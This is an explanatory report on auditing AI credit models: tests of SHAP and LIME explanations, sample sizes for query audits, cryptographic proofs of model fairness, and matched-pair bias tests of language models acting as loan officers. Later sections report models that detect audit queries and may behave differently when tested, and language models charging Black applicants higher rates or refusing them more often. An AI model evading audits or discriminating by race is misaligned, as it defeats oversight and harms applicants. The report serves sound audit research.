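Blattner and colleagues' study page lists the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures as funders, and regulators observed advisory board meetings. The team masked the companies' names in the results and changed the labels from chapter to chapter. Masking the names probably made it easier to recruit vendors, but a bank that buys one of these tools can't look up whether that tool did well.

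### Testing explanations without an answer key

The team measured fidelity (whether the inputs a tool names relate to the model's decision), consistency (whether tools agree) and usability (whether the explanation helps the person who gets it). Fidelity is the closest of the three to explanation faithfulness, and the team had to measure it without a list of the model's true reasons.

In the first fidelity test, the team looked for a neighbour, meaning another applicant with very similar values on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too. In the second test, the team changed the four inputs in the refused applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It then made the same change to four random inputs and to the four inputs most closely correlated with the named ones.

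| | Raw SHAP | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours accepted | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: change in predicted default | −4 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: change in predicted default | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |

On the complex models, the four inputs that raw SHAP named beat both the random and the correlated ones every time, so it clearly found something real. LIME did little better than chance. The worst LIME version had 42 percent of neighbours accepted, more than for inputs picked at random, and "improving" the inputs that LIME named raised the predicted risk slightly on average. The worse of the two absolute SHAP versions, which ignore plus and minus signs, had 24 percent of neighbours accepted, so even that small choice can make a good tool worse.

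The logistic regression results show why one test is not enough. Raw SHAP was better at finding neighbours whom the model also refused, while LIME's inputs produced the larger fall in risk, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either result.

Each test also has a weakness. Suppose a model relies on the share of their credit limit that people use, but a tool names their card balance instead. People with similar balances often use similar shares of their limits, so the neighbour test may pass even though the tool named the wrong input. The comparison with correlated inputs is better at catching this mistake, but it changes some inputs while leaving related ones alone, which rarely happens in practice.

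Even the best tool's four inputs explained only part of a refusal. Changing them got at most 15 percent of the applicants below the 10 percent cut-off on the complex models. Blattner and colleagues point out that many of the 3,000 applicants were far above the cut-off and that no four inputs out of hundreds can have much effect. That is a fair defence of the tools, but it means the "principal reasons" in a refusal letter may be only the four largest of many small ones.

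The team had no known correct answers to check the tools against, so it claimed only that some tools did better than others and better than the random and correlated inputs. It could not show that the inputs the tools identified were the most important.

### How often the tools disagree

The study counted how many of the four reasons in an applicant's refusal letter would match if two different tools explained the same decision by the same model. It averaged this count over 3,000 people and every pair of tools.

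| Matching reasons out of four | All nine | Raw SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Complex models | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Two tools picking reasons at random would share on average about 0.4 reasons on the logistic regression and 0.02 on the complex models, so even LIME does better than chance. But two good tools still disagree on more than half of the reasons for a complex model.

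The logistic regression result is more surprising. In such a model, an input's contribution to the underlying score is its weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the reference average, so there is an exact answer once everyone agrees on the reference group and the scale. Yet the raw SHAP tools matched on only 2.4 reasons out of four. Different reference groups or different rules about which inputs to consider could explain this. One company, for example, left out every input that wasn't continuous or whose effect could change direction.

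Blattner and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between tools is about detail. One tool may list payments that were 30 days late and another payments that were 60 days late, but both would appear as "delinquency" in a letter. They write that grouping related inputs and allowing for correlations resolves most of the disagreement between the better tools on complex models. But sorting the inputs into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, only reduced the mismatch between raw SHAP tools from 2.2 reasons out of four to 1.75. Most of the mismatch disappeared only when the team used four broad product labels, such as "mortgage" or "credit card", which would be nearly useless as reasons in a letter. The correlation figures give the argument some support. Inputs that two raw SHAP tools ranked in the same position had an average correlation of 45 on a scale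 of 0 to 100, compared with 17 for random pairs.

The law doesn't require two tools to agree. A lender could run several tools and keep the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons. An auditor can guard against this by checking that the lender chose its tool, settings and reference group before it saw the letters.

Reasons also change when the model does. XGBoost and the large neural network were almost equally accurate, but only 30 percent of the reasons the same raw SHAP tool gave for them matched. The two models may have learned different patterns, so the mismatch isn't necessarily a fault. But a bank that replaces its model may send a returning applicant different reasons even if their finances haven't changed.

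### From the tool to the letter

The team could not test how a lender turns technical inputs into the short phrases that applicants read in the letter, because the credit bureau required it to hide the names of some inputs. According to the Massachusetts attorney general, Earnest's drop-down menu went wrong at this step.

Grouping also creates problems. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of a model that treats late mortgage payments as much riskier when the mortgage is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A letter that cites only late payments is accurate but omits the effect of the mortgage balance. If the letter also cites the balance, the borrower might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on something else.

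Many people expect a refusal letter to tell them how to get approved next time. The team tested whether the tools could provide this advice by asking the companies for changes that an applicant could make within a year, preferably no more than four. On the logistic regression, the proposed changes would have led to approval for 80 percent of applicants on average. The figure was 36 percent for XGBoost and 27 percent for the large neural network. One tool reached 98 percent on XGBoost, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person. Of those changes, 28 percent were larger than any the team had seen in a year of real data.

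For about a third of applicants, the suggested changes had nothing in common with the reasons the same company had given for the refusal. The two can differ because the main reason for a refusal may be something the applicant can't undo, such as a bankruptcy. A lender that wants to give advice therefore needs a separate method and test. Fairness work has the same problem. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a workshop paper by Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), reported that dropping the inputs a tool identified as the source of group disparities did not produce less discriminatory alternatives.

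### Should lenders use models simple enough to read?

A lender could avoid most of these problems by using a model that needs no explanation tool. In a scorecard with 15 inputs, the score is the sum of the points for each input, so a validator can recompute any refusal by hand. The lender still has to choose a reference group, but it doesn't have to rely on an approximation. Developers can also constrain a more complex model, for example so that an extra missed payment can never improve someone's score. An explanation tool could still overstate or understate the effect of missed payments, but having too few of them could never be a reason for refusal.

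The usual reply is that complex models predict better and that tools can explain them well enough. The study supports the first part. In 100 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, XGBoost would rate the defaulter as riskier in about 87, and the logistic regression in 82. Better ranking can mean fewer loans to people who can't repay and more to people whose creditworthiness older models underestimate. FinRegLab expects the gains to reach millions of people who are hard to assess with traditional models and data, including disproportionate numbers of Black, Hispanic and lower-income consumers. The second part has some support too, since raw SHAP did well in both fidelity tests.

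But the logistic regression was a weak baseline. The team let an algorithm choose its 44 inputs and set it up by trial and error, whereas a bank's modellers would spend months on theirs. Four of the companies also built models, and these give a better idea of how much predictive power a model loses by being readable. One used only 20 inputs and a proprietary method that the company designed to be easier to interpret. Another was an XGBoost model with the kind of constraints just described. The results are anonymous, but the lowest AUC among all six company models was 0.844, so these two models must have scored at least that. That is well above the logistic regression and at most 0.027 below the best model in the study.

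That doesn't settle the argument, because Blattner and colleagues did not evaluate the benefits of inherently interpretable models, and a 20-input model built with a secret method may not be readable to an outsider. A gap of 0.027 could also be worth a lot of money to a large lender. Still, the lender should have to show what it gains from the complexity. A validator can ask for the best readable model the developers could build on the same data, and compare its default losses and approvals with those of the complex model. If the developers never built a readable model, they have no evidence that the complexity is worth it.

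### What a validator can sign

Blattner and colleagues said in 2023 that they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of these tools in the context of consumer lending regulation. Their figures come from applications made in 2011 and 2012, models that never went into service, and tools that vendors have had more than three years to change. A bank can't use these figures as evidence about its own letters, but it can repeat the tests on its own model and refusals with the access a validation team normally has.

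The validation file should first record who is in the reference group, what period they come from, and why they were chosen. The validator can then generate the reasons again using the other comparison that Regulation B accepts and count how many letters change. A high count doesn't make the letters unlawful, but the bank should know about it.

The validator next tests stability. Many tools sample at random, so the validator runs the same 1,000 refusals twice with different samples. If the reasons change in 30 letters, the underlying rate of change is probably between 2 and 4 percent. The reasons those 30 people received depended partly on which sample the tool drew. The bank can use larger samples until fewer letters change, or flag close calls for review.

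The validator should also repeat both fidelity tests, including the comparison with correlated inputs. The neighbour test has the extra advantage of using real applicants, because both LIME and SHAP can be fooled by a model built to detect the artificial applicants they create and treat them differently from real ones. The study cites a 2019 paper by Slack and others that describes this trick. A bank's own validators may not suspect their colleagues of using it, but an outside evaluator of a vendor's model should consider the possibility.

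A known-answer test can provide the correct answers that the study lacked. The validator builds a small scorecard with fixed weights and a fixed reference group, works out the four largest contributions by hand, and checks whether the tool finds them. If the tool fails on a scorecard with 15 inputs, it should not be used to write letters for a model with 600. Passing is weaker evidence about how the tool will perform on the larger model, since LIME did much better on the simple model than on the complex ones.

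Finally, someone has to trace a sample of refusals through to the letters applicants receive, including refusals made by an automatic rule without the model.

After these checks, a validator could sign a statement such as: "For version 4 of the model, using applicants just above the pass mark as the reference group, 970 of 1,000 letters kept the same four reasons when we reran the tool. In 940, changing the named inputs lowered the predicted risk more than changing closely correlated ones." Another validator with the same files could repeat the work and get a similar answer. Nobody could check the statement "these are the real reasons" this way, because it doesn't specify a reference group. A regulator with only query access could change the inputs and observe the score, but would have to ask the bank which reference group it had used.

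## What queries can establish, and what cryptographic proofs add

A consumer group or journalist who wants to test a lender usually has only query access. They can measure a gap in approval rates by sending enough applications.

### How many applications it takes

Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of one group and 45 percent of another. The adverse impact ratio is 0.90, right at Relman Colfax's limit. The tester accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the true rates are equal (95 percent confidence), and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80 percent power). The number of applications needed from each group is:

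n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the chosen confidence and power. The formula gives about 1,560 per group, or 3,120 in total. Because it divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small gap takes a large sample.

| Approval rates to tell apart | Applications per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
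| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 |
| 50% and 45%, for ten groups against one comparison group | 2,650 |

The last row allows for several tests. A tester who makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 0.5 percent level for each comparison lowers that chance to about 5 percent, but the tester then needs about 29,000 applications for the eleven groups.

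If the tester samples real applicants, smaller subgroups require larger samples. A random sample needs about 16,400 people to detect the same 5-point gap if 5 percent of applicants belong to the subgroup, and about 78,500 if only 1 percent do. A tester who invents applicants can avoid this problem by choosing how many belong to the subgroup.

Two groups' rates can differ even when a test finds no significant gap. With 1,560 applications per group, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.5 points either way. A measured gap of 2 points would not be significant, but the true gap could be 5 points.

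Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) show in *ZK-SR117* how much such estimates vary on real data. They trained a simple approval model on public records of US mortgage applications from 2022. On the records kept for testing, the model's approval rates for white and nonwhite applicants differed by 6.5 percentage points. Their first batch of 64 applications included only 12 nonwhite applicants and gave an estimate of the gap that was far off. When they repeatedly drew random samples of 8,192 applicants, the middle 95 percent of the estimates ran from 3.9 to 9.1 points. With samples of 32,768, that range narrowed to 5.5 to 7.7 points.

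Matched pairs need far fewer applications. The Student Borrower Protection Center used this approach with Upstart, submitting requests that differed only in the college. If 6 percent of pairs go against one group and 1 percent go against the other, about 220 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point difference. But this test only shows whether changing one detail changes the decision, so it misses gaps that arise because the groups differ in income or credit history.

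### One population, one version

The measured gap in approval rates between two groups depends on who the test applicants are. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of both groups among people earning over $50,000, but 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other among people earning less. If 80 percent of the test applicants in each group are high earners, the gap is 2 points. If 30 percent are, the gap is 7 points. Both figures are correct for the applicants tested, but they describe the lender's real applicants only if the two sets of applicants have similar incomes.

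The result also applies only to the model version the tester queried. At 50 applications a day, 3,120 would take about nine weeks. Upstart's model changed during a test only slightly longer than that, and a tester who doesn't notice such a change averages results from two models. A firm can also replace its model after the test. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that larger audits and stricter fairness limits reduce, but do not eliminate, a firm's ability to manipulate its model afterwards. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines the related risk that a firm could recognise audit queries and answer them differently.

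### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can find failures by querying a system, but can't rule them out with any finite number of queries without further assumptions about the system. If 3,000 randomly chosen applications produce no absurd decisions, then at 95 percent confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or 1,000 people in a million applicants.

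Casper and colleagues also point out that an auditor who can only send queries can't study the parts of a system separately. At Earnest, for example, an outsider could not have told which refusals came from the automatic rule and which from the model. They add that explanation methods based only on queries often fail to identify which inputs caused an output, and that query audits give developers little help in fixing the problems the audits find. An outsider with query access also couldn't have retrained Upstart's model to look for a fairer one.

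Many of their examples come from image and language models, in which an odd input can trigger bizarre behaviour. A credit model with 40 inputs from a credit bureau is less prone to this, so this part of their argument is weaker for lending.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the necessary minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. The two positions are compatible, and AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, includes both. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describe the standard's requirement as open-ended queries at minimum, and ideally access to the model's internals.

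Newer theory supports Casper and colleagues on the limits of queries. *Fairness Auditing* cites a proof by earlier researchers that if a model is flexible enough, no strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling. Such a model's answer for one applicant need not reveal anything about its answer for the next, so a tester can't reduce the sample sizes above by choosing queries more carefully.

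*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method that chooses queries to narrow the range of possible fairness results. This does not appear to contradict the theorem, because choosing queries carefully can help when a model treats similar cases similarly, and the theorem concerns models that need not do so. The method also estimates fairness for a fixed pool of texts and needs numerical scores, while a loan applicant may see only a yes or no.

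Query access is enough to measure an approval gap in a known population at a known time. It gives weak evidence about rare failures and the reasons for decisions, and it can't establish that next month's customers will face the same model. Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors deeper access under safeguards, for example in a secure room at the company or through software that lets them analyse a model without copying it. Cryptographers propose instead that the firm keep the model secret and prove specific facts about it.

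### How to prove something about a hidden model

The lender first commits to a model by running its parameters and some random numbers through a function that produces a short string. It then gives the string to the auditor or publishes it. Nobody can work out the parameters from the string, and the lender can't find a second model that matches it.

Next, the lender uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model has a stated property, such as an approval gap below 5 points on a particular data set. This kind of proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. If the claim is false, the verifier will almost certainly reject the proof. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that models with fixed, private parameters reached stated levels of performance or fairness.

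Finally, the lender proves that each customer's decision came from the committed model. Without this step, it could certify one model and use another.

### OATH, step by step

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, built a system that covers all of this for models that turn a person's data into a score. Their main fairness measure is demographic parity, which compares the approval rates of two groups, a and b, with a public limit θ:

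|P(approved | a) − P(approved | b)| ≤ θ

One of their tests used Default Credit, a public data set of 30,000 credit card customer records with 23 attributes. They divided the customers by age and used a logistic regression model.

For certification, the lender trains the model in private and chooses a score cut-off for each group so that the gap stays within θ. It commits to the model, the cut-offs and the data, then proves that it calculated each decision correctly and counted the approvals in each group. The auditor learns that the gap is within θ, but does not see the model or anyone's record. This took 154 seconds on a laptop.

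During service, a customer sends the lender a signed application and receives a signed decision. The customer then sends the auditor a fingerprint of both, which reveals nothing about their contents. This took 0.23 seconds, because the lender doesn't have to prove anything yet. If the records later conflict, the signatures show whether the customer or the lender changed them.

In the audit, the lender commits to its records of all the decisions and proves that the gap across them is within θ. The auditor then draws a random sample with equal numbers from each group. For each sampled decision, the lender proves that the committed model produced it and that the record matches the customer's fingerprint. With a sample of 7,600 decisions, the audit took about 83 minutes.

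Unlike in a query audit, the auditor in OATH uses the sample only to catch false records. The lender calculates the gap from every decision, so the gap has no sampling error and describes the people who actually applied.

Suppose the lender falsifies records to change the reported gap by ε. Changing one decision in a group of N people moves that group's approval rate by at most 1/N, so the lender must falsify at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the two groups. If the auditor checks ν decisions from each group, then:

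Chance of escaping ≤ (1 − ε/2)^ν

With a sample size of ν = 3,800, a lender that hides 1 percentage point has at most a 5-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection, and one that hides a quarter of a point has at most a 0.9 percent chance. The paper gives the 5-in-a-billion figure for ν = 1,000, but the formula gives 0.7 percent for that sample size.

The number of checks depends on how small a lie the auditor wants to catch, and hardly at all on how many customers the lender has. The rest of the audit takes longer with more customers, because the lender must commit to every decision and count it.

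### A certificate for each customer

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses a different definition of fairness. Its system gives each customer a certificate with a lower limit on how far the person's other details could change before the model's answer starts to depend on a protected characteristic, such as sex.

Yadav and colleagues tested their certification method on three data sets, including two on loans, Default Credit and German Credit. The models were tiny neural networks with two hidden layers, the largest with eight units in one layer and two in the other. A certificate for German Credit took 1.17 minutes on average. They assume that the lender has already committed to its model, and they did not build that step.

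A certificate like this might reassure a woman that the lender would have treated a man with the same file the same way. But the lender could still approve fewer women overall, because the model could rely on inputs that differ between men and women. OATH measures that overall gap, but a lender could pass its test even if a customer's sex affected the decision on her application.

### What the proofs leave open

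A proof can be valid even if the data are false. Franzese and colleagues assume that customers submit truthful data, that no one creates fake customers, and that the lender, customers and auditor do not collude. They leave truthfulness to other mechanisms, such as legal penalties for lying on a loan application. OATH also requires data on which group each customer belongs to. A US lender that estimates race from names and addresses could prove that it added up the estimates correctly, but not that the estimates were accurate.

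Uddin and colleagues found a mortgage record whose loan-to-value ratio was about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably because someone had entered a placeholder code. They capped extreme values at published limits, which reduced the approval gap on the full test data from 9.1 to 6.5 points. That change was far bigger than the 0.3-point error in their final proof, and an auditor who checked only the proof would have missed it.

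Someone also has to choose the fairness measure. A lender that approved half of each group by lottery would satisfy demographic parity, even though many of its borrowers couldn't repay. OATH's separate cut-offs also raise a legal problem in the US, where setting them by race or sex would be disparate treatment. A US lender could presumably commit to the same cut-off for everyone and still use the rest of the system, as long as the gap stayed within the limit.

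None of these proofs shows that the lender needs the model it chose, or that it looked for a less discriminatory alternative.

### The closest work to a bank

The prototype by Uddin and colleagues comes closest to actual use in bank supervision. Their model is a logistic regression with four inputs: income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, and loan-to-value ratio. They divided 32,768 applications into 32 batches and produced a proof for each in about 4 seconds. Checking all 32 proofs took less than 2 seconds. The proved gap was 6.2 points, close to the 6.5 in the full test data.

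The team also retrained the model to see whether an old proof would still pass. Each version's proof passed the check for that version, but the first version's proof failed the check for the second. An examiner could use this to catch a bank that presents last year's proof for this year's model, provided the examiner knows which version the bank is using.

The prototype does not implement several important parts of the design. A supervisor is meant to choose the applications at random after the bank has committed to its full set of records, so that the bank can't pick favourable ones. The prototype instead used a fixed, published value to choose them, with no prior commitment to the full set. The bank also makes no separate commitment to the model's parameters. The team found that its software could not properly represent gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost.

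The paper maps its proofs to SR 11-7 and describes that guidance as current, although the agencies had replaced it four months earlier. The paper's discussion of effective challenge is still useful. Uddin and colleagues note that cryptography can prove that a validator signed a report, but not that the validator did a serious review. They identify one earlier system of this kind for financial regulation, designed for the EU's AI Act. No bank or insurer is confirmed to have given a supervisor such a proof about a model in use.

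### Secure hardware as an alternative

A bank could instead run the audit inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that produces a signed record of what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design that ties an audit result to fingerprints of the model and the test and can then link that result to each answer a user receives.

Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that this is much faster and easier to set up than zero-knowledge proofs. But the examiner has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that using this method to check whether the deployed model is the one that was tested would become feasible in one to four years.

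According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon sell protected computing, but as of September 2026 they did not offer it through their main services for running hosted AI models. Banks that rent their models therefore can't yet count on it.

### Do the proofs scale?

Model size is not the main obstacle to proving that a credit model is fair. *FairZK* (2025) proved fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It uses the parameters and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't have to prove each person's decision, but it also doesn't measure the fairness gap among a lender's actual customers. Franzese and colleagues estimated that OATH would need 9.7 seconds of background computing per decision for an image model with 42.5 million parameters, or about 112 days on one machine for a million decisions.

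Large language models are much bigger, but proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are improving quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an early system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper presents a much faster method that checks samples of the calculation, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how models behave as well as on cryptography.

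*Sable* (2026) reports that a newer system, FlashProve, takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token (a word or part of one) for each parameter the model uses. At that rate, a proof for a model using 10 billion parameters on a 1,000-token loan file would take about 6 seconds. Proving a sample of 7,600 decisions, as in OATH, would take roughly 12 hours. The bank would still have to prove the approval gap separately. Also, proving which model wrote a summary doesn't show that the summary matches the file.

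FlashProve also proves a simplified version of the calculation, which can differ slightly from what the provider's servers run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks random samples of the calculation the servers actually performed. The provider commits to its hidden instructions as well as the model, so a bank could detect a change to either. But with the default settings, the proof guarantees only that less than half of the computation, and less than half of the generated text, broke the rules. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof.

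## Language models as loan officers: matched applications and stated reasons

A cryptographic proof can show which language model answered a request, but not whether an applicant of another race would have received the same answer. A tester with query access can check this with matched applications, which are two loan files that differ only in the applicant's race or in something that signals it, such as a name. The tester submits each file in a separate session and counts how often the two decisions differ.

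Economists developed this method to test employers by sending them job applications under different names. The Student Borrower Protection Center used a version of it in its requests to Upstart.

### The 2024 mortgage experiment

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, applied the method to lending. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 from the public records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The records include income, debts and the loan amount but no credit scores, so the team tested each application with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They sent each application to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo six times, once for each combination of credit score and race (Black or white). The prompt stated the applicant's race and asked whether to approve the loan and what interest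 rate to offer, from 3 to 10 percent.

The 2025 version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues), also covers requests that signalled race only through a name or a city. For cities, it compares those with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state. Every gap in the table disadvantages Black applicants or applicants whose name or city suggested they were Black.

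| Signal of race | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City | 0.3 points (not significant) | 0.06 points |

Stating that an applicant was Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, a Black applicant with an average-sized loan would have paid about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white applicant.

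The team repeated the stated-race test on eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval results varied. One of Meta's models approved everybody, so a yes-or-no test could not reveal whether it treated applicants differently by race. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74 percent of those about a Black applicant. When it answered, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than white applicants.

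Adding the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the interest rate gap.

The team also used 1,000 loans with repayment records to check whether Black borrowers were riskier, and found no significant difference in late payment. That comparison is weak because the estimate is imprecise. In conference slides for the same project, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) put the difference at 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the true figure could be anywhere from about −7 to +9 points. The results from the matched applications don't depend on this comparison, because a lender is not allowed to use race even if race predicts default.

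Bowen and colleagues treat mortgage approval as a test case for other uses of language models, such as customer service, where a model routinely sees names and addresses. They do not expect lenders to approve mortgages with an off-the-shelf model.

### Working out a paired test

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 matched pairs to a model. In 940 pairs, both applicants get the same decision. In 40, the model refuses only the applicant from group A, and in 20 it refuses only the one from group B.

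The 940 pairs contain no evidence about which group the model favours. If the signal made no difference, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to go either way, and the tester would expect about 30 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

z = (40 − 20) ÷ √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

A result at least this lopsided would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. The gap in approval rates is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The tester therefore has good evidence of a gap but only a rough idea of its size.

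If the tester treated the files as 2,000 unrelated applications instead of matched pairs, approval rates of 60 and 58 percent would give a z of only 0.9.

Random variation can hide the same gap, because a language model may answer an identical request differently the second time. If chance added another 70 flipped decisions in each direction, the tester would see 110 flips in one direction and 90 in the other. The gap would still be 2 points, but z would fall to 1.4. A tester can measure this variation by sending the same file twice, or by pairing two names from the same group.

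Running many comparisons also raises the z-score needed for significance. With 36 comparisons, the simplest correction for false alarms requires a z of about 3.2, so 2.6 would not be enough.

### Do the results hold on newer models?

Names seem to affect recent models' decisions much less. The clearest comparison across generations comes from a hiring study, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which used 24,024 pairs of CVs per model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. For GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, the counts were 871 and 904, so it still gave the two applicants different answers in 7 percent of pairs. The nearly even split could come from chance or from reactions to particular names that cancel out, and only repeated runs could distinguish the two.

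*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested language models on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that included credit scores. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England but wrote in their own names. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.27 percent of applicants with typically white names and 27.13 percent of those with typically Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. The margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 points, so the test would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the 1.3 points that Bowen and colleagues found for names. Two other open models also treated the names alike.

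*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five larger and more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on lending, hiring and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. For ratings, the study could rule out a gap as large as one earlier research found in charitable aid decisions. For rankings of loan applicants, it could neither detect nor rule out a gap of that size. All the lending results come from 12 basic credit files.

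Some models now favour the groups that the 2024 models put at a disadvantage. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Every race and gender effect they flagged favoured minority or female applicants. In the simplest scenario in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), approval confidence at low credit scores was higher for Black applicants than for white ones. A lender using such a model could still be breaking the law, which bans unequal treatment in either direction.

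*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the neighbourhood affects a model's decision, using 8,373 pairs built from real mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023. One version in each pair kept the original neighbourhood's figures for relative income and minority population, and the other used figures from a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Three of four small open models refused the version with the original figures significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7 percent of applications with the original figures and 34.0 percent with those from the white neighbourhood.

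Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the models that treated Black and white names alike in Tripathy and Buckmann's test. A model that passes a test using one signal of race can therefore fail badly when the signal is different. The two studies also used different loan files. Agarwal and colleagues had no credit scores to include, and they point out that a model with so little financial information may give more weight to the neighbourhood. Their prompt also stated the minority share as a number, which a bank would have little reason to do. Testing a model on complete files with ordinary street addresses would be a fairer guide to a bank's own risk.

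The simple instruction that worked on GPT-4 Turbo did not work reliably on other models. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but giving it the role of a fair lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen2.5 7B to comply with lending law widened its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues did not use each model's own prompt format, which may have affected how the models responded to these instructions. A bank that relies on such an instruction still has to test its prompt with and without it.

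The large 2024 approval gap has not reappeared in name-only tests of newer models. But the three name studies did not test interest rates, where all eight of the 2024 models had disadvantaged Black applicants. They could therefore miss a model that approves both applicants in a pair but offers one of them a higher rate.

### What can mislead the tester

The wording of a prompt can change the result of an audit. *Position* (2026) describes an audit of Qwen2.5 7B in which one rule, to raise an alert if any group's score exceeds 0.05, gave opposite results depending on the family of prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect from two rewordings of their instructions, but they nearly reported one. Black names had scored 0.32 lower with the new wording, but that part of the test had paired the two groups with different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference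 shrank to 0.01.

The order in which applications are listed can affect a model's rankings as much as race does. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, applicants gained 0.11 places from being listed first. That was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. A bank that uses a model to rank applications should shuffle them first.

Most test files are much simpler than real loan files, with perhaps a dozen facts and no bank policy, correspondence or scanned documents. Software that writes the variations can produce odd combinations, such as an applicant in Arcuschin and colleagues' study who had a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation. Names can signal social class as well as race, so a gap in results between two names may not be entirely due to race.

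A model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names associated with different races, and the models ranked all four applicants equally every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89 percent of cases, without being prompted to.

The models also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may not mean that the models were hiding their preferences. The experiment can't show whether the models recognised a test or just noticed that the applications were otherwise identical. Either way, a tie is very weak evidence of what the model would do with ordinary applicants, who are never identical.

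Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test. They gave the four applicants files of different quality and rotated the names so that each racial group had strong and weak files equally often across the set. The models' responses then identified it as a fairness test without prompting in only 2 percent of cases. When the models had to choose the purpose from a list, they chose a fairness test in 70 percent of cases. But they also chose it for 74 percent of similar requests with no racial contrast, so the list itself seems to have suggested the answer.

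Sending the two applications in separate sessions gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, though a line stating the applicant's race can be enough to reveal the test. When Claude 3 Opus refused to answer Bowen and colleagues, it often objected to the inclusion of race.

Even a sound result soon goes out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes thirteen months of repeated fairness tests on pitches to investors. In that time, providers retired two of the models and removed a third, and a fourth changed while keeping the same name. An auditor should expect a test report to give the date and the exact model version.

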